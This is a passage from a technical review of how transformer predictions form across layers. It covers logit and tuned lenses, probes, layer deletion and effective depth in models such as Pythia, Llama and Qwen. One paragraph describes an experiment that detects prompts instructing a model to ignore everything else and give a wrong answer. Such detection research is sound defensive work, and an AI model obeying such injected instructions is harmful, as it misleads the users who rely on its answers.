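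If the logit lens shows nonsense at layer 10, the answer may be missing, or it may be present in a form that the output head can't decode. A clear and correct answer is more informative, because the lens adds no trained part that could have supplied it. In chess, researchers still have to allow for luck, since a random choice among a few dozen legal moves would sometimes be right.

### Adapting the logit lens to Leela

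In Leela's Post-LN design, researchers can't simply send a middle layer's vectors to the policy head, because those vectors would normally first go through two more normalisations, each with its own learned scales, in every remaining layer. Belrose and colleagues designed their lens mainly for Pre-LN models and left a Post-LN version of OPT out of their comparison.

Sandmann and colleagues took the idea of setting later sublayers to zero and worked out what it should mean in a Post-LN network. To decode the state after layer $k$, they run layers 0 to $k$ as usual. In each later layer, they set the attention and feed-forward outputs to zero but keep the two normalisations, without their learned biases. Each normalisation then does the following to the vector at every square:

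$$h \leftarrow \gamma \odot \frac{\alpha h - \mathrm{mean}(\alpha h)}{\mathrm{std}(\alpha h)}$$

Here $\gamma$ holds the learned scales, one for each entry of the vector, $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and $\alpha$ is DeepNorm's constant, which cancels because it multiplies both the top and bottom of the fraction. After layer 9, there are ten of these steps before the policy head, and after layer 13 there are two.

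The readout has to keep the scales because they apply to everything the earlier layers wrote. Without them, the policy head would get a vector with the wrong proportions. The effects of the scales also compound. If one entry had a scale of 1.1 at each of ten normalisations and another had 0.9, the first would end up about 7.4 times as large relative to the second.

Sandmann and colleagues recompute the means and standard deviations from the shortened run instead of taking them from the full one. At any one square, this changes the vector's length but not the relative sizes of the earlier layers' contributions, because the same number divides them all. It also gives the policy head vectors of a normal size. The ordinary logit lens does the same when it applies the last normalisation to a middle layer's vector.

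Whether to drop the learned biases is less obvious. When Sandmann and colleagues write the final vector as a sum, the normalisations' biases appear next to the biases of the attention and feed-forward sublayers. They therefore count the normalisations' biases as part of what the later layers add, and drop them too. But a bias could help to translate between layers, as $b_l$ does in the tuned lens, and then dropping it would make the readout worse. They checked this by keeping the biases, which changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer and left the set of forgotten puzzles nearly unchanged. The policy head keeps its own biases in both versions, so some bias may remain.

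Finally, the vectors of all 64 squares go through the policy head together. Each move's logit depends on two squares, so both squares' vectors have to come from the same layer. In a language model, the lens can decode each token's vector separately.

The small effect of the biases supports the method, but it tests only one of the choices. Early layers might still represent good moves in a form that the policy head can't decode, in which case the lens would underestimate them. Surprisingly, the lens gave meaningful policies even at the input, before layer 0. Sandmann and colleagues suggest this may be because each square receives extra processing before that layer.

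### Trained and untrained lenses on newer models

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, show how far apart the two kinds of lens can be. They studied eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. At each layer they trained what they call a representation lens:

$$\text{logits}_l = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\big((I + A_l)h_l + b_l\big)$$

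This is the tuned lens written slightly differently, with $A_l$ as a correction to the identity matrix $I$. They also used Belrose and colleagues' code and loss, with 226 million tokens of training text.

They then counted how often each lens's top token matched the full model's. In the 32-billion-parameter version of each family, the representation lens matched for about 20% of tokens at layer 1, with a vocabulary of about 100,000. The logit lens almost never matched until late in the network. Lombardo and colleagues give 28–33% for layer 1 elsewhere in the paper, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the gap between the lenses is large either way.

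Across the eight models, the logit lens matched the final token about 1% of the time in roughly the first fifth of the layers and 3–10% in the middle ones. It reached 30–50% only in the last fifth. The representation lens rose to about 56% in the middle layers. Someone using only the logit lens could easily conclude that these models form their predictions near the end of the network.

Lombardo and colleagues conclude that the information is present from the earliest layers, in directions that overlap with one another and don't line up with the output head. But some of the early success may come from the lens. After one layer, a vector still depends heavily on the current token, which can be a strong clue on its own. "States" often follows "United", for instance, and a trained map can learn many such pairs. One way to check would be to train the same map on the vectors that enter the first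 layer, since any accuracy it reached there could not come from the layers. Lombardo and colleagues also use the maps to divide each model's layers into three geometric phases, but they describe their evidence for the phases as correlational.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports a similar gap when decoding what individual units in the middle layers add to the stream. The logit lens was accurate about 5–8% of the time, and a learned linear lens 30–36%. The paper also traces how a model continues a phrase about the "best of times" with the word "worst". The tuned lens shows the computation behind that word six layers earlier than the logit lens does. The layer at which a model is said to "decide" could therefore shift by several layers if the decoder changes.

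A trained lens isn't always better. *LatentLens* (2026) introduces a decoder for language models that also take images, which are fed in as visual tokens. On those tokens, the tuned lens beat the logit lens for only one of four models, by 1.8 percentage points, and did worse for the other three. The new decoder did much better than both on every model. A likely reason is that the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, but these models usually aren't trained to predict a word at a visual token, so their output there contains little useful information.

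In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a tuned lens did slightly worse than the logit lens on at least four of six language models. This tuned lens could only rescale and shift each entry of the vector, so it couldn't undo a rotation. That limit weakens the evidence from its failure to find an answer, because a more flexible decoder may still succeed. The paper instead treats the limit as strengthening the evidence, though it also proposes trying rotations and small nonlinear networks next.

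### What is decodable and what the network uses

A successful readout shows that the layer's vectors contain the information and that this decoder can extract it, but the network may not use it. Conversely, *PatchLens* (2026) notes that information the model relies on later may never appear among a lens's top tokens.

The same problem came up earlier with probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to detect a property, such as a word's grammatical role, in a network's vectors. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two safeguards. A probe can score well by memorising which words have the property, so researchers also train it on random labels, one for each word. If it learns those just as well, its accuracy on the real property means little. The second safeguard is to remove the direction the probe found and check whether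 the model's performance drops.

Bracket sequences make a good test because researchers know what information the task requires. To close a bracket correctly, a network must identify the last open bracket. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that probes could decode this bracket from small transformers, along with the nesting depth and a measure of distance. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on the task, while blocking the attention link to the last open bracket ruined performance. The two interventions differ in kind, so their effects aren't strictly comparable, but the networks didn't need everything the probes could decode.

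The layers where probes best decode information can also differ from the layers where the network uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the tokens that covered objects altered the answer, although probes could extract little about the count from them. In the last layers, probes could easily decode the count from those tokens, but changing them no longer had an effect. Probe accuracy alone would have wrongly suggested that the object tokens mattered most near the end.

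A probe's direction also doesn't identify the features that drive the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe for true and false statements with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a vector into many separate features. When the researchers removed features chosen partly by how active they were, the model's behaviour changed in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as when they removed the features most closely aligned with the probe's direction.

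The logit lens decodes a vector that is more closely connected to the final output. In a Pre-LN network, this vector stays in the final sum, so whatever supports an answer at layer 10 also supports it directly at the end. But the later layers also take the vector as input, and their effect on the answer can outweigh the direct one. Suppose a feature directly adds 2 to the logit of A, but also causes the later layers to subtract 5. The feature raises A's logit in the lens's output, yet removing it would raise A's final logit by 3 (ignoring the effect of the last normalisation).

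To find out what the network uses, researchers have to change something inside it, run the remaining layers and measure the effect on the output. They can remove a component (ablation) or replace an activation with its value from another input (activation patching).

Replacing an entry with zero can be misleading. If the entry is always near 50, whatever the input, later layers may depend on that constant, and setting it to zero could ruin the output even though the entry carries no information about the text. Belrose and colleagues therefore replaced entries with their average over many texts or their value on another text. Both replacements keep such an entry near 50, so a large change in the output is better evidence that the network was using information about the particular input.

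## How a language model's prediction changes with depth

On average, the prediction decoded from a language model improves from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues applied the tuned lens to the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, open models that share an architecture and training text, and measured the perplexity of the decoded predictions on 16.4 million tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity fell with each successive layer, and its curve across layers varied less between separately trained models than it did with the logit lens.

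These curves support the weakest claim about refinement, that the loss falls with depth. Because each layer has its own trained map, the curves show that a simple map can extract more about the next token from later layers. They don't show how any one layer's update relates to the loss.

### The gradient test on a language model

To study the updates, Belrose and colleagues repeated an experiment that Jastrzębski and colleagues had run on image classifiers. They used Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers, and about 16 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. At every layer, they computed the cosine between the layer's update and the gradient of the loss. The cosine is negative when the update points in a direction that lowers the loss.

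At every layer, the cosine between the update and the gradient of the loss was negative at least 95% of the time, but its size never exceeded 0.05. At a cosine of -0.05, the angle is about 93 degrees, and only 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. The rest of the update doesn't change the loss to first order, though it may hold information that later layers need.

The cosines are small, but the downhill tendency is real, because random vectors this long usually have cosines even closer to zero. Belrose and colleagues joined the 4,096-entry vectors of all 2,048 tokens in a sequence into one vector of 8,388,608 numbers. They then compared 250 random vectors of this length in pairs. Only 5% of the pairs had a cosine below −0.0006, while nearly all the measured cosines were below that value.

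Joining the tokens also means the 95% refers to whole sequences. Suppose the cosines for single tokens average −0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and all the updates and gradients are equally long. About a third of the tokens would then have positive cosines, so their updates would point toward higher loss. But if the tokens were independent, the average over 2,048 of them would have a standard deviation of only 0.001, so nearly every sequence would have a negative cosine. The result is good evidence that layers reduce the loss over a sequence, but much weaker evidence that they reduce it for each token.

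The test is also harder to interpret in the early layers, because it uses the gradient of the loss from a logit-lens readout, which often decodes those layers badly. An update that looks neutral on this test may still improve the prediction in a form that the output head can't yet decode.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Belrose and colleagues also removed each of Pythia's 32 layers in turn. Removing the first did serious damage, but removing any other barely raised perplexity. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) extended this approach in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They deleted single layers or swapped two neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, then compared the output with that of the intact model on text from the Pile.

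Models with layers deleted or moved kept 72–95% of their original top-choice accuracy without retraining. Changes to the middle layers did the least harm. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined every model's predictions, spreading probability over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers was about as harmful in some models, but GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions.

Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Small updates would explain this. If layer $a$ normally runs before layer $b$, the two orders give

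$$\text{normal:}\quad h + F_a(h) + F_b\big(h + F_a(h)\big)$$

$$\text{swapped:}\quad h + F_b(h) + F_a\big(h + F_b(h)\big)$$

When each layer's update is small enough that it barely changes what the other layer computes, applying layers $a$ and $b$ in either order gives a result close to $h + F_a(h) + F_b(h)$, whereas deleting layer $a$ loses $F_a(h)$. Swapping the layers can therefore be harmless even if they do quite different things, so a harmless swap isn't evidence that they repeat one operation.

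### Four proposed stages

Starting from the uneven damage, Lad and colleagues propose that inference passes through four stages: detokenisation, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening. They examined 16 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi families.

Detokenisation means joining the pieces of words and names that the tokeniser has split. Early attention heads mostly attend to the last few tokens, and attention becomes less local in deeper layers. In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 links the last piece of a long word such as "refurbishments" to the earlier pieces, most strongly to the first, but doesn't do this for random tokens. This head is a clear example of the proposed mechanism, though detokenisation doesn't explain the damage from deleting the first layer. Lad and colleagues treat that layer as an extension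 of the embedding that puts the input into the form all later layers require.

In the feature engineering stage, the model is thought to work out what words mean in context without making much progress on predicting the next token. Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. Over the early and middle layers, the logit lens gave distributions with high entropy, with the probability spread over many tokens.

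The probe results are good evidence that information about meaning builds up by the middle layers. The claim that the model makes little progress on prediction there is weaker, because it depends on the logit lens, which missed much of what Lombardo and colleagues' trained lens decoded in those layers. The model may be making steady progress in a form that its output head can't decode.

Prediction ensembling begins about halfway through the layers. From there, the logit lens's output falls in entropy and moves towards the model's final output. Lad and colleagues looked for the cause in individual neurons, the units inside feed-forward sublayers. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Multiplying this vector by the unembedding matrix gives the neuron's direct effect on every token's logit. A "prediction neuron" strongly raises the logits of a few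 tokens, and a "suppression neuron" strongly lowers those of a few.

Prediction neurons appear around the middle of the models and are most common at about 85% of the depth. The logit lens's output approaches the model's final output fastest in the layers where these neurons become more common. This match is partly a result of the method, because both measurements use the unembedding matrix. A neuron that promoted the right token in a form this matrix doesn't decode would not count as a prediction neuron, and the logit lens would also miss its effect.

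To test whether the neurons work together, Lad and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL passages of 24 tokens and trained probes to predict whether the last token ended in "-ing". The probes used the activity of 32 selected neurons at the token before it. Some single suppression neurons did about as well as the model, and groups of prediction neurons sometimes did better, which shows that the information is spread over several neurons. The probes had the advantage of being trained on this one question, while the model has to choose between all tokens.

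In the last few layers, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons and the feed-forward sublayers make larger additions to the stream. Lad and colleagues call this residual sharpening and suggest that these layers remove features that are no longer useful. To test this, they ran each of five consecutive layers twice. When those layers were in the second half of the model, the final distribution became more concentrated. Repeating layers at 80–90% of the depth also improved scores on some benchmarks, which overconfidence alone would not explain. Lippl and colleagues had found that repeating the last block of a stage in an image classifier lowered accuracy, so the effect of repetition seems to depend on the network, the layers or the number of repeats.

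Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer can belong to several stages, and that individual tokens may take different paths. The four stages are therefore best understood as describing the kinds of work most common at each depth.

### Early guesses and common tokens

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) describe the process as "guess, then refine". They used the tuned lens on GPT2-XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and gave the models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. They grouped every token by how common it is in Wikipedia, then recorded which group each layer's top prediction came from.

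The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text. In Pythia 6.9B, they account for more than 75% of the top choices at the first layer, but only about a third of the final ones. Tokens outside the most common thousand are the top choice for about 10% of passages in the early layers, and their share roughly quadruples by the end.

Later layers replace most early choices. When Pythia's first-layer choice is one of the ten most common tokens, the final layer has a different top choice almost 80% of the time. When the first-layer choice is outside the hundred most common, the final choice differs close to 100% of the time. These figures imply that only about 15% of all first-layer choices match the final answer. Gupta and colleagues interpret this as the model making statistical guesses until it has gathered enough context to replace them.

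The common tokens could instead come from the lens. Suppose that a layer's vectors contained no information about the next token. The best the lens could do would be to give one distribution $q$ in every context. Its average divergence from the model's final distribution $p$ would be

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\big] = \text{constant} - \sum_v \mathbb{E}[p(v)]\,\log q(v)$$

which is smallest when $q(v) = \mathbb{E}[p(v)]$. In other words, the lens would learn each token's average probability. If "the" had the highest average, at around 5%, it would be the top choice at every position. All of the top choices would then come from the ten most common tokens, even though the lens gave those tokens only about a quarter of the total probability. A lens with no information would thus produce an even stronger version of Gupta and colleagues' pattern.

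Gupta and colleagues considered whether the lens creates the pattern and give three replies:

- The tuned lens's average probability for each token is close to the final layer's, so the lens doesn't give common tokens too much probability. But this is what its training should achieve whether or not the layer contains any information. Common tokens can dominate the top choices without having too much probability overall.
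- They train the lens in the same way at every layer, yet common tokens dominate only in the early ones. The objection predicts this too, because later layers contain more information about the next token.
- They trained a new lens for Pythia 6.9B with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top choice in the early layers.

The retrained lens is the most direct test, but how to interpret its result depends on how the masking worked. If the researchers skipped most positions where the model predicted "the", the lens could still learn that the word is common, because the model also gives it some probability in many other contexts. If they instead reduced the word's term in the loss at every position, the best lens would give "the" about a thousandth of its usual probability, whatever the layer contained. It would then be hard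 to explain on either account why the retrained lens still predicted "the".

The logit lens doesn't help decide the matter. In the early layers, it mostly gives tokens outside the thousand most common. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens failing to decode those layers. That explanation is plausible, but it means the early guesses show up only with a trained decoder.

The first layer seems to contain some information about the next token. A lens that always chose "the" would be right about 6% of the time, against the 15% worked out above, if "the" has the same share of the ten most common tokens in the final predictions as in the text. The extra matches could come from simple word pairs such as "United States". A cleaner test would be to train a second lens on vectors shuffled between contexts, so that no vector holds information about the next token it is paired with. Common-token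 choices that both lenses made couldn't be evidence of a prediction by the model.

The evidence clearly shows that information about the particular next token increases with depth, and that most early top choices change as a result. It is still unclear whether early layers actively promote common tokens or contain so little information that the lens defaults to an average prediction.

### Which tokens settle early

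Gupta and colleagues also measured the layer at which the model's final choice first becomes the top choice, using 100,000 passages for each part of speech. In both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, this happens at around layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the", and at about layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. At layer 10, the lens's top choice is almost twice as likely to match the final choice when the final choice is a function word or punctuation mark as when it is a content word.

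The base-rate problem affects this result as well. If the lens gives "the" by default, it will be right from the start whenever the final answer is "the". Gupta and colleagues found the same order when they measured the last time the token became the top prediction, instead of the first time. That rules out brief, accidental appearances, but not a default answer that was right all along. Function words may need less computation, but the measurements would look similar if these words were only more common.

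Answers to factual questions are less affected, because few of them begin with very common tokens. Gupta and colleagues used questions that the models answered correctly. When the answer was a single token, it first became the top prediction at around layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama 3. When the answer had several tokens, the first token did so at about layer 25 in both models. In Pythia's three-token answers, such as "New York City", the first, second and third tokens became the top prediction at about layers 27, 20 and 12, respectively.

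The later tokens of an answer are easier to predict because the model has the earlier ones as input. Once "New York" is in the text, "City" is a likely continuation even without the question. It is less clear why the first token of a long answer takes more layers than a one-token answer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model has to anticipate the rest of the answer, but questions with long answers also differ from those with one-token answers in their subjects and in how common the answers are. When the models answered incorrectly, long answers did not take more layers than short ones, but the last token of a two- or three-token answer still settled at an earlier layer than the first.

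### From possible answers to one answer

Predictions change in a clearer pattern on questions with a fixed set of answers. Gupta and colleagues gave the models four worked examples followed by a new question, then tracked the average rank of each allowed answer across the layers. The tasks included MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with options A to D, and labeling the sentiment of a sentence as positive or negative. The allowed answers rose from low ranks to the top in the first half of the model, then changed places with one another in the second half.

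These averages don't show strong biases towards particular answers. On MMLU, Pythia 6.9B changed its top choice repeatedly and favoured A in the middle layers. On the sentiment task, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer. A correct "positive" in a middle layer is therefore weak evidence that the model has understood the sentence by then.

An activation patching experiment supports the division without using a lens. The researchers copied one layer's vector at the last token of a sentiment question into the same layer while the model was answering an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when the patch was in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was in a late layer.

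This is probably because the remaining attention sublayers can still collect information from the rest of the MMLU prompt after an early patch, whereas after a late patch the sentiment answer is already in the vector and too little processing remains to replace it. The experiment thus shows roughly the depth at which the last token's vector starts to determine the kind of answer the model gives. It doesn't show that the later layers reason about the options, as Gupta and colleagues say they do.

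They then compared the patching result with the first layer at which the lens ranked all the allowed answers above every other token. The two agreed well in three of the models. In Llama 3 8B, the lens put the change too late, and one sentiment question shows why. Gupta and colleagues list the lens's top two tokens for it at each layer, without their probabilities:

| Layer (from 0) | What the lens ranks highest |
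|---|---|
| 6 | "neighborhood" |
| 7–14 | A line break |
| 18 | "neutral" is among the top two |
| 19–26 | "positive" is first |
| 27–28 | "positive" is first, "neutral" second |
| 29 | "positive" is first, "negative" second |

By layer 19, the lens's top choice is a suitable answer, and it stays the same from there. But the examples allowed only "positive" and "negative", and "neutral" ranks above "negative" until layer 29. The model appears to settle on a sentiment label long before it ranks both allowed labels above the alternatives. Someone who tracked only the top choice would therefore see no change in the last ten or so layers listed, but would place the decision at layer 29 if they waited for both labels.

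For some other inputs, the model settles on a prediction much earlier. When Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, the tuned lens gave very confident predictions from early layers once the model had processed "It was the best of times". They suggest that the model had partly memorised the passage. The model may only need to recognise a famous quotation, so this example is weak evidence of how it continues an unfamiliar sentence.

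The path a prediction takes through the layers also differs between normal and manipulated prompts. Belrose and colleagues took nine multiple-choice tasks and added an instruction telling Pythia 12B to ignore everything else and print a wrong answer. They recorded the tuned lens's log probabilities for the possible answers at each layer, then fitted standard outlier detectors to the paths from normal prompts. On five of the tasks, the detectors separated manipulated prompts from normal ones almost perfectly.

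This doesn't prove that the useful information was in how the prediction changed between layers. On those five tasks, the manipulation also changed many final answers, so the final prediction may have been enough to identify the prompt. On one set of yes-or-no questions, for example, accuracy fell from 67% to zero. A detector that used the hidden states of one middle layer did equally well on the same tasks.

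### Equal steps through the layers

A very different picture comes from He and Su (2024), who argue in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* that every layer contributes equally. They don't decode a distribution over tokens. Instead, they use each token's number in the vocabulary, $x$, and fit a linear regression that predicts the next token's number from a layer's vector. Their measure is the share of the variance that the regression leaves unexplained:

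$$\mathrm{PR}_l = \frac{\sum (x - \hat{x}_l)^2}{\sum (x - \bar{x})^2}$$

Here $\hat{x}_l$ is the prediction from layer $l$ and $\bar{x}$ is the average token number. He and Su found that this residual shrinks by nearly the same factor $\rho$ at each layer:

$$\mathrm{PR}_l \approx \rho^{\,l-1}\,\mathrm{PR}_1$$

The correlation between layer number and the logarithm of the residual was between −0.983 and −0.997 in models that included GPT-2, three generations of Llama, Mistral 7B, and two that aren't transformers, RWKV and Mamba. In Pythia 1B, the residual could rise with depth before training, and the regular fall appeared after about 8,000 of 143,000 training steps. He and Su didn't find this pattern when they tested next-token prediction in BERT, which was trained to fill in missing words instead.

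The regularity is striking, but a token's number is a strange thing to predict. If the next token is equally likely to be number 300 or number 30,000, the regression's best prediction is 15,150, which belongs to an unrelated token. Many tokenisers give lower numbers to more common tokens, so the measure may partly reflect how well a layer predicts whether the next token will be common or rare.

The gains are also small. For GPT-1, $\rho$ is about 0.993, so over its 12 layers the residual falls to $0.993^{11}$, or about 93% of its first-layer value. Over such a short range, a curve with equal proportional steps is almost a straight line, so it's hard to tell from the data which of the two fits better. He and Su conclude that a model has reached half of its predictive ability at its middle layer. That follows for their residual on a logarithmic scale, but it needn't hold for perplexity or the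 share of correct tokens.

They also found that in deeper layers, the regression was worse at recovering the current and previous tokens and better at predicting the next two. At least by this measure, the vector gradually changes from a record of the input into a prediction as it passes from layer to layer.

### Three geometric phases

Lombardo and colleagues looked for changes in where a layer stores its prediction. For each layer of their Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models, they took the matrix $A_l$ from the trained lens and found the $k$ directions in the residual stream to which it applies the strongest corrections. They compared these directions with those of the next layer:

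$$\text{similarity}_l = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{r=1}^{k}\cos\theta_r$$

The $\theta_r$ are the angles between the two sets of directions. A similarity of 1 means the lens reads from the same part of the stream at both layers, and 0 means the two parts are at right angles.

The similarity rises in the early layers, stays fairly level in the middle ones and falls in the last ones. Lombardo and colleagues divide the layers into three phases at the points where this trend changes. On average over eight models, the phases take up 20%, 59% and 21% of the layers. They propose that the model assembles candidate tokens in the first phase, selects among them in the second and converts the selected token into the form that the output head requires in the third.

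Other measurements fit this description. During the first phase, the share of positions where the model's eventual prediction already ranks first rises from 20% to 35%, and the stream's vectors spread over more directions. The number of directions levels off in the second phase and shrinks in the third, where the layers make large updates along only a few directions. Extra depth mostly lengthens the second phase. In the Qwen models, each additional layer lengthens the second phase by about 0.89 layers and the third by almost nothing. In OLMo 2, each additional layer lengthens the second phase by 0.62 layers.

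However, the method would have found three phases in almost any profile, because it smooths the curve and then looks for exactly one bend in each half of the network. Lombardo and colleagues checked that curves with a single broad peak fit well, but a curve can rise and fall gradually without any real boundary. The directions also come from the lens's corrections. The lens has little left to correct near the output, and this may cause some of the final drop in similarity. The lens's accuracy changes smoothly across all three phases.

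### How the accounts fit together

| | What they measured | How prediction changes with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | Logit lens, probes, neurons, deleted layers | Four stages, with prediction beginning about halfway |
| Gupta and colleagues | Top choices of the tuned lens | Common tokens first, then replacement by specific ones |
| He and Su | Regression on token numbers | Equal proportional gains at every layer |
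| Lombardo and colleagues | Directions used by a trained lens | A short start, a long middle and a short end |

The studies agree most about the two ends of the network. Lad and colleagues found that models depend heavily on the first layer and often on the last, while Lombardo and colleagues found that the directions the lens reads change fastest near the ends. Both also describe the last fifth or so of the network as preparing the output. Prediction neurons are most common there, and the logit lens finally matches the model's answer there for a large share of tokens.

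The accounts disagree about the middle layers. Lad and colleagues place the start of prediction around halfway, but this falls well inside Lombardo and colleagues' second phase, where the geometry shows no corresponding change. Trained lenses also decode partial predictions from much earlier layers. The halfway boundary is probably where predictions begin to take a form that the output head can decode. Lad and colleagues could test this by repeating their entropy measurements with a tuned lens. If the entropy then fell steadily from the first layers, the boundary would be an artifact of the logit lens.

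He and Su's equal steps don't necessarily contradict a division into stages, or the finding that deleting the first layer does far more damage than deleting a middle one. Their regression measures how well the next token can be predicted from a layer's vector, while deletion measures how much the rest of the network depends on that layer. A layer can add little to the prediction and still be essential because later layers need its output. He and Su's result conflicts more directly with that of Gupta and colleagues, since both studies track predictions, but an average residual can fall steadily even when the top choices for different tokens change abruptly at different layers.

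All of this evidence comes from fairly small, open models. The newest families, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, date from 2024 and early 2025, and the largest model has 32 billion parameters. Gupta and colleagues did not study models trained to write out their reasoning, leaving these for future work. Such a model can spread a calculation over many tokens, so its layers may need to do less computation for each token.

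## Whether later layers do new work

A prediction can improve with depth for two reasons. Later layers may compose, meaning that they use earlier layers' results to compute new ones, just as calculating (3 + 5) × 2 requires the sum before the product. Or each layer may only correct the prediction slightly, and make much the same correction whether or not the layer before it ran. Extra layers would let the network do longer calculations in the first case, but would only make its predictions more precise in the second.

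Researchers can't tell from loss or accuracy curves whether later layers do new work, because the prediction improves either way. They have to test how much the layers depend on one another.

### Testing whether layers build on each other

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, did this in three ways. The most direct was to skip a layer. They ran a prompt and recorded what every layer added to the residual stream, then ran it again without layer $s$. For each later layer $l$, they computed the relative change in its addition:

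$$\text{effect}_{s \to l} = \frac{\|F_l(h_l) - F_l(\bar{h}_l)\|}{\|F_l(h_l)\|}$$

Here $\bar{h}_l$ is the stream in the run without layer $s$. A large effect means that layer $l$ uses something that depends on layer $s$, and an effect near zero means that it works independently of layer $s$.

Skipping an independent layer can still change the answer, because in a Pre-LN network whatever the layer adds also reaches the output head directly.

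Csordás and colleagues also measured the size of each update relative to the stream and the cosine between the two. A cosine near zero suggests that the layer writes something new, a negative cosine suggests that it erases existing features, and a positive cosine suggests that it strengthens them. This is a rough guide, because networks store many features in overlapping directions, and a layer that erases one feature while writing another shows up only as erasing.

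Finally, they compared a shallow model with a deep one by training a linear map from every layer of the first to every layer of the second. If the deep model uses its extra layers for new computations, no layer of the shallow model should predict the results of those computations well. If it only does the same computations in smaller steps, the two models' layers should match best at the same relative depth.

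### What the tests found in Llama and Qwen

Most of the results come from Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. In the first half of the model, the updates stay fairly large relative to the stream. Around the middle they shrink sharply, especially in the attention sublayers, and they grow again only in the last few layers. The cosine also changes around the middle, with most earlier layers partly erasing the stream and most later ones strengthening what is there.

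Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers added. Skipping one in the second half changed later layers' contributions much less, yet affected the output predictions about as much. Independent corrections would be expected to produce this pattern. The weak effects are more convincing because Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest effect over all tokens and prompts, which would reveal even an occasional dependence. However, the effects are weak partly because the updates are small.

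Another version of the test skipped a layer only for the tokens up to some point and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few layers near the top. Some decline is unavoidable, because a layer's output reaches later tokens only through the attention sublayers above it, and the last layer has none above it. But a layer just past the middle still has dozens, so most of the drop must have another cause. The second half seems to work mainly on predicting the next token.

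Harder problems didn't make the model use later layers more. Csordás and colleagues summarised each layer's effect on later tokens as an importance $e_l$ and computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by importance:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

The score stayed flat across the difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and across questions that require chaining more and more facts together. The MATH test used 20 examples at each level. A separate arithmetic test replaced one token's vector at one layer with an average vector, to find the layer up to which the model still depended on that token. If Llama 3.1 8B worked through a calculation step by step across its layers, it should depend on the numbers for the last step until later layers than the numbers for the first, but it depended on all of them until about the middle layer.

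To compare models, Csordás and colleagues mapped Qwen 2.5 1.5B onto Qwen 2.5 14B, which took 80 GPU-days. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, and they conclude that the larger model is more likely a stretched version of the smaller one. This is the weakest of the three results. It rests on one pair of models, and layers at the same relative depth could match best even if the larger model also computed extra features. The error measure also gives most weight to the largest entries of the vectors, so a map could score well and still miss small features that matter.

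Some models don't fit the pattern. Qwen 3 32B uses all its layers: the early ones mostly gather information independently, and from around layer 40 the model combines it across tokens. Small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic also used more layers for later steps of a calculation, though this result comes from inspecting four examples by hand. Among 132 base models on a public leaderboard, greater depth predicted a higher score, even after controlling for width.

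### Model size, reasoning training and difficulty

Effective depth is the share of a model's layers that build new features on which later computation depends. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, studied how it varies across the Qwen 2.5 family. They estimated it from the layer at which one of three things happens:

- the average cosine between update and stream turns from negative to positive
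- the divergence between the logit lens and the final output falls below half its maximum
- the logit lens's top five tokens overlap with the final top five by more than 0.3

They also compared the base models with DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek trained from them to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. On GSM8K, the first two measures gave these shares of the layers:

| Size | Layers | Cosine: base | Cosine: reasoning | Divergence: base | Divergence: reasoning |
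|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Qwen had specialised the two smaller base models for maths. Apart from two odd values, the shares change little with size, so larger models have more layers of both kinds. Training for long reasoning doesn't consistently raise the shares. The 0.07 is almost certainly a failure of the measure, because the same model scores 0.75 and 0.89 on the other two tasks. Hu and colleagues also describe their logit-lens measures as somewhat unstable.

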